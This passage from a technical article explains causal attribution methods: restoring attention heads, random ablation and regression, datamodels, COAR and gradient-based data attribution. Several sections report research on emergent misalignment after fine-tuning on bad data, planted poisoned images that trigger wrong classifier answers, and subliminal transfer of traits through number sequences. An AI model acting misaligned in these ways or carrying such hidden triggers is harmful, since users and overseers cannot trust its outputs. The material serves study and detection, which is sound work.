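| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring five heads | After restoring random heads |
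|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

If the original model gives almost no misaligned answers, changes in these heads account for about 41% of the effect of the medical data and about three quarters of the other two effects. These figures are imprecise because they come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. The remaining 11% to 23% of misaligned answers must depend on other components or on changes in how the model uses the restored outputs.

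### Different data, different mediators

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Fine-tuning on answers written by people also sometimes produced rambling, mildly misaligned responses, but the latent was not very active in those models. They regard this as a separate phenomenon. In mediation terms, fine-tuning on human-written answers is another exposure that leads to a similar outcome by a different path.

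Researchers now disagree about whether bad training data always works through the same direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones and compared the resulting directions. In Olmo, an open model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with an average of −0.04. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found nearly unrelated directions across its datasets, in a somewhat different setting.

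Such a direction includes every difference between the two groups of answers, including subject and format. Two directions could therefore look unrelated even if the same persona latent contributes a little to both. Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing that model's own direction reduced it.

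Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's representations and misalignment was −0.73. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, and they conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. But the same pattern would appear if fine-tuning activated a persona latent more strongly on prompts similar to the training data, so the correlation does not rule out a persona as the mediator.

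The strongest evidence for a persona that exists before fine-tuning comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had the original model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted a few directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The experiment shows that this model needed the directions to learn from the bad data, but it doesn't show that they affect only the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

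## Removing training examples or components at random and regressing the output

Most of the interventions described so far changed one candidate at a time, or a set the investigator had already chosen. They can miss a component's effect if another component compensates for the change. The investigator can instead remove many candidates at once, chosen at random, over many runs, and then regress the output on which candidates each run kept. Of the designs in use, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for marginal screening, because the investigator controls how the candidates vary.

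### What random removal does to the ranking

Let zⱼ be 1 if a run keeps candidate j and 0 if it removes it. In every run, a separate random draw decides the fate of each candidate, which stays with probability a. The covariance between any two candidates is then zero, and the covariance between a candidate and the output is

cov(zⱼ, Y) = a(1 − a) × (average Y when j stays − average Y when j is gone)

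Dividing the covariance between zⱼ and the output by the variance of zⱼ, a(1 − a), gives the slope of a regression on candidate j alone. This slope equals the average output when j is kept minus the average when j is removed. Because only the random draw determines whether j stays, no hidden common cause can produce this difference. The difference is therefore the causal effect of keeping j, averaged over random selections of the other candidates.

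All the candidates have the same variance, so ranking them by correlation with the output also ranks them by the size of this average effect. In a linear model, every candidate with a non-zero coefficient has a non-zero correlation. If an experimenter could switch the candidates on and off independently, Fan and Lv's hidden variable X₄, which has a coefficient of −10.6, would rank first.

A joint regression still helps, because it removes the noise that other candidates add to each estimate. Suppose 100 of 500 candidates each add 1 to the output, the other 400 add nothing, and the output has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 runs with a = 0.5, a one-at-a-time estimate has a standard error of about 0.32, since the other 99 relevant candidates vary from run to run. Some irrelevant candidates will score almost as high as relevant ones. A regression on all 500 accounts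 for that variation and has a standard error of about 0.09.

Many researchers remove a fixed share of the candidates at random instead of drawing separately for each one. Keeping one candidate then leaves room for one fewer of the others, so the keep-or-remove indicators for any two candidates have a correlation of −1/(p − 1), or about −0.00002 with p = 50,000 candidates. The slope for a candidate therefore measures its effect minus the average effect of the others, which makes little difference if most effects are close to zero.

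### Two candidates that can replace each other

Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two candidates is present:

Y = max(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

Removing only z₁ or only z₂ from the full model doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one candidate at a time would discard both. In the random design, z₂ is kept with probability a. Keeping z₁ adds nothing when z₂ is also kept and adds 1 when z₂ is removed, so the average effect of z₁ is 1 − a. The table compares this case with two others.

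| Output is 1 when | Effect of z₁ in the full model | Regression, a = 0.5 | Regression, a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both are present | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Exactly one is present | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

The regression easily detects the two backups when each run removes half of the candidates. When each run removes only 5%, each backup's effect is a tenth as large, and detecting it against the same noise takes about 500 times as many runs. In the earlier self-repair example, where head B replaced most of head A's contribution, the regression at a = 0.5 gives effects of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, compared with 0.1 and 0 when each is removed alone.

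The second row also describes a chain in which one candidate acts only through the other. Removing either candidate breaks the chain, so random removal gives both the same effect, unlike a joint regression on observed values. The investigator doesn't need to know which candidate comes first.

The third row at a = 0.5 is the earlier case of the two coins, so randomising the candidates does not protect against interactions that cancel out. The effects alone also cannot distinguish the first two rows at a = 0.5, so telling them apart requires adding the product z₁z₂ to the regression as a variable.

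No single value of a, the probability of keeping each candidate, suits every case. If any one of m candidates is enough, each has an average effect of (1 − a)^(m−1). With ten candidates, this is 0.002 at a = 0.5 and 0.39 at a = 0.1. If all ten are necessary, the average effect is a^9, which is 0.002 at a = 0.5 and one in a billion at a = 0.1.

Backups of this kind occur in training data. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 altered images among 50,000 to make an image classifier give a wrong answer whenever it saw a certain mark. Removing up to half of the training set at random had no effect on the wrong answer, because enough altered images remained. An effect appeared only in runs that kept between 10% and 50% of the images.

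Nobody knows that range in advance, so Lin and colleagues draw a new value of a for each run. This makes the candidates correlated, because a run with low a leaves out most of them. To remove the correlation, they replace the values 1 and 0 with numbers proportional to 1/a and −1/(1 − a). At a = 0.2 these are 5 and −1.25, which average to zero because 0.2 × 5 = 0.8 × 1.25. The same holds for every other a, so the candidates are uncorrelated. Lin and colleagues prove that each regression coefficient is then proportional to the candidate's effect, averaged over the values of a.

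### Three hundred thousand image classifiers

The best-known use of this design is on training data. A training example is a cause of the trained model. It is not a mediator between a prompt and an answer, because changing the prompt does not change the data the model was trained on. If the exposure is the presence of the example, the model's weights and activations mediate its effect on the answer. The regression measures the example's total effect but does not show which of those mediators carry it.

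Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the training set. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on a single graphics card, so a machine with eight cards needed about a week for all of them. The outcome for a test image was the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They used the same classifiers for every test image, and fitted a separate lasso for each, with 50,000 candidates, one per training image.

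Without the penalty, a regression on all 300,000 classifiers predicted new results less accurately than a well-tuned lasso on 10,000. The lasso's predictions for new random halves of the training data correlated at over 0.99 with the true outcomes, which were averaged over 100 classifiers per half. Some of this correlation comes from pooling easy and hard test images, whose average scores differ whatever the training data, but predictions and outcomes were also correlated within individual images.

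A stricter test is to remove images chosen using the regression, since these sets are very different from a random half. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen by several rules, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the 300 test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier wrong on average. The best competing method would have had to remove over 600. They confirmed by retraining that their sets were large enough for more than 90% of the test images.

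Feldman and Zhang had earlier used the difference between the two averages directly, which amounts to marginal screening. Ilyas and colleagues show that with random halves of the training set and enough classifiers, this estimate becomes equivalent to an unpenalised joint regression. In practice, Feldman and Zhang's estimates predicted the outcomes less well than the lasso on every measure Ilyas and colleagues tried, though they also used fewer classifiers and a yes-or-no outcome.

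Lin and colleagues also used knockoffs to control the share of false selections. An example's twin is a second random draw of whether to include it, which is not used in training. This avoids the main difficulty with Enkhbayar's twins for sparse latents, because the investigator generates the draws and knows their distribution exactly. In the experiment with 50 altered images, about 12,500 classifiers trained from scratch produced a list that was 97% correct on average but contained only 54% of the altered images. Fine-tuning the full model on each subset instead made it practical to use about 18,700 models, and the share found rose to 87%.

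Their theory explains why so few models can be enough for 50,000 candidates. If only k of the p candidate examples have an effect, the number of models the lasso needs grows in proportion to k log p. This number stays low only if k is small, which is a reasonable assumption for a planted attack but less so for an ordinary ability that a model learns from much of its data.

### Random ablation of a model's components

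Removing internal components is much quicker than retraining, because each run takes only a forward pass. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. COAR sets a random subset of a model's components to zero, records the output for one input, and fits an ordinary linear regression. The components are small groups of weights, such as one filter in an image classifier or one row of a weight matrix in a language model. The correlations in the table are between the predicted and actual outputs for new random ablations.

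| Model | Components | Share removed per run | Runs per input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, larger photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

For ResNet-50, effects measured by ablating one filter at a time correlated at only 0.34 with the outcomes of random ablations, compared with 0.65 for COAR's estimates. COAR's extra runs do not explain the gap, because it still did better with a fifth of them, fewer than it would take to ablate every filter once. But the test favoured COAR, because it used the same kind of random ablations on which COAR had fitted its coefficients. COAR's estimates also left more than half of the variation in the outcomes unexplained.

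Shah and colleagues kept 90% to 97.5% of the components. By the calculation above, two components that can fully replace each other would then each receive an effect of only 0.1 to 0.025. Removing half of the components would make such pairs easier to detect, but a model that has lost half its components may no longer do anything useful.

Like the ablations of single latents, COAR tests only the second path, from mediator to output, but one of its experiments comes closer to testing mediation. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which half of the aeroplanes carried a blue square, so adding the square to other pictures misled it. They compared each filter's effect on ten images with the square to its effect on the same images without it. In a linear model, setting a mediator to zero lowers the output by β times the mediator's value. The difference between a filter's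 effects on the two versions of an image is therefore β times the change that the square causes in the mediator, which is αβ.

Ablating 25 of the filters with the clearest differences raised accuracy on test images with the square from 37% to 84%, and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than one percentage point. The classifier had been right on 89% of images without the square, so the ablation recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the square. A small set of components can mediate most of an exposure's effect, at least when the effect comes from a simple, deliberately planted rule.

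An investigator could use the same design on SAE latents with fewer runs, because only the latents active on the prompt can be ablated. A few hundred active latents would require thousands of runs instead of hundreds of thousands.

### From retraining to gradients

Regressing a model's output on which training examples were included takes too much compute for large models. *DsDm* (2024) notes that fitting one such regression has required training at least thousands of models. Later methods mostly use gradients instead of retraining, much as attribution patching uses gradients instead of patching each activation separately.

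The most accurate of these so far is probably the one that Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, developed. Give each training example a weight w, equal to 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. The method computes how the final output would change if each weight changed slightly, by working backwards through every step of the training run. It then predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their gradients:

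change in output ≈ −Σ gradientⱼ, over the removed examples j

The backward calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. It has to be repeated for each prediction being explained, but each run covers all the training examples. It describes one particular model, because the order of the data and the starting weights stay fixed, whereas the regression describes an average over the models that random variation in training would produce.

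Researchers judge such methods by the linear datamodeling score, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs when they retrain on random subsets. With 1% of the training data dropped, Ilyas and Engstrom's method scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier gradient methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions become less accurate as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), the score for an image classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

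These scores carry little information about backups. In the example with two interchangeable candidates, the gradient with respect to z₁ is 1 − z₂, which is zero in the full model, so the method would give both candidates an effect of zero, as single removals do. A random removal of 1% takes out both members of a particular pair only once in 10,000 trials, so an evaluation with 300 retrained models would almost never detect the mistake. The gradient can replace the regression with less computation when a is close to one, but it cannot replace a regression on random halves.

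Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. One backward calculation can give the gradient of a weighted sum of predictions, and their method estimates the separate gradients from a limited number of these sums. For 500 predictions on a small language model, the method reached a correlation score of 0.55 with 100 backward calculations, compared with 0.995 with the full 500.

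Checking the results also takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) trained five small GPT-2 models on each of 100 random halves of the data, and describes such tests as intractable for the largest models. It recommends a substitute that takes a further training step on the top-ranked examples and measures how the answer changes. The two measures agreed closely across attribution methods, except for one that ranks examples by the similarity of their representations. Random variation between training runs also adds noise to the score, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for it.

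### Number sequences that pass on a love of cats

Searching the training data for examples that resemble a behaviour can miss the ones that caused it, although it would be far quicker than removing examples at random and regressing the output. Cloud and colleagues reported an example of this, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model on these sequences, which did not mention cats. The second model sometimes acquired the preference and named cats as its favourite animal.

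A search for text about cats would find nothing in this training set, and a person reading the examples would have no reason to suspect them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the general aim of attribution as finding "causal influence rather than lexical similarity". Random removal measures how the output changes when examples are left out, whatever those examples look like.

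Researchers disagree about how often this kind of transfer occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and one Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a Gemma model. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it shows that a training example's visible content can be a poor guide to its influence.

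Removing single examples might not reveal the cause if thousands of sequences each contribute a little. Each effect may be too small to detect, and the lasso's assumption that only a few examples matter would be false. The investigator would do better to treat each data source as one candidate and remove all its examples together.

Lin and colleagues tested a design of this kind on product reviews. They divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups, then randomly removed whole groups and individual reviewers within the remaining groups. After training 1,500 models, they had found about 60% of the reviewers whose reviews they had altered, with almost no false selections. Removing reviewers without regard to groups had not yet found any by that point.

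### Interactions, duplicates and damaged models

A linear regression gives each candidate a fixed effect, whatever else is present. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a task in which this is badly wrong. A small model had to combine arithmetic steps, and several groups of training data taught the same step. With two steps and three sources for each, the model can answer when

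[1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] × [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)]

equals 1. The sources within each bracket are backups for one another, and the answer needs at least one source from each bracket. Multiplying this out gives products of up to six variables, but the formula itself is short. Heidari and colleagues therefore fit sums and chains of simple factors, instead of a separate coefficient for every combination.

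With 24 groups and results from 1,024 subsets, one version of their method had a normalised prediction error of 0.07, compared with 0.67 for a linear regression and 0.35 for one that also included all the pairs. When they removed every source for one step, its error in predicting the damage was about half that of the linear regression. The advantage was smaller on data they had not designed around interactions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the share of variation explained rose from 58% to 67%. On a news classification task, their method did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

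These experiments had few candidates. Twenty-four groups form 276 pairs, while 50,000 training examples form about 1.25 billion. A researcher can look for interactions among a few sources of data, or among candidates that an earlier screen kept. But a screen that uses average effects may already have dropped candidates that interact.

Near-duplicates are the most common form of redundancy in training data. Removing examples independently prevents one problem that correlated methylation sites cause, because whether a run keeps one copy is unrelated to whether it keeps another, even if the two are identical. But each copy's average effect still shrinks as the number of copies grows. Ilyas and colleagues saw this with a test photograph that had near-duplicates in the training data. The near-duplicates got the largest coefficients in a regression on random tenths of the data, but not in one on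 random halves. The drawback of keeping only a tenth is the number of training runs, since they trained 1.5 million classifiers for that setting.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy also lowers the performance of gradient methods on language models. Choosing the top-ranked examples can also select redundant ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples separately ignores interactions between them. For instance, two copies of one example may rank first and second, even though removing the first- and third-ranked examples together would have changed the answer more.

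Ablating 5% of a model's filters by setting them to zero also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, a problem that retraining on half of the data avoids. In ResNet-50, each run zeroes 1,136 filters at once. Shah and colleagues stress that setting components to zero does not truly remove them, but shifts the activations away from their usual values. The coefficients are therefore averages over ablated models, and a component may matter more or less in those models than in the intact one.

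Removing fewer components keeps the model closer to normal use, but makes it rarer for a component and its backup to be removed together. For GPT-2, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.89 when Shah and colleagues tested with 1% of the components removed, and 0.83 with 5%. Replacing components' values with those from another prompt, instead of with zero, would keep each activation within its normal range, but a random mixture of values from two prompts can still be a combination that no real text produces.
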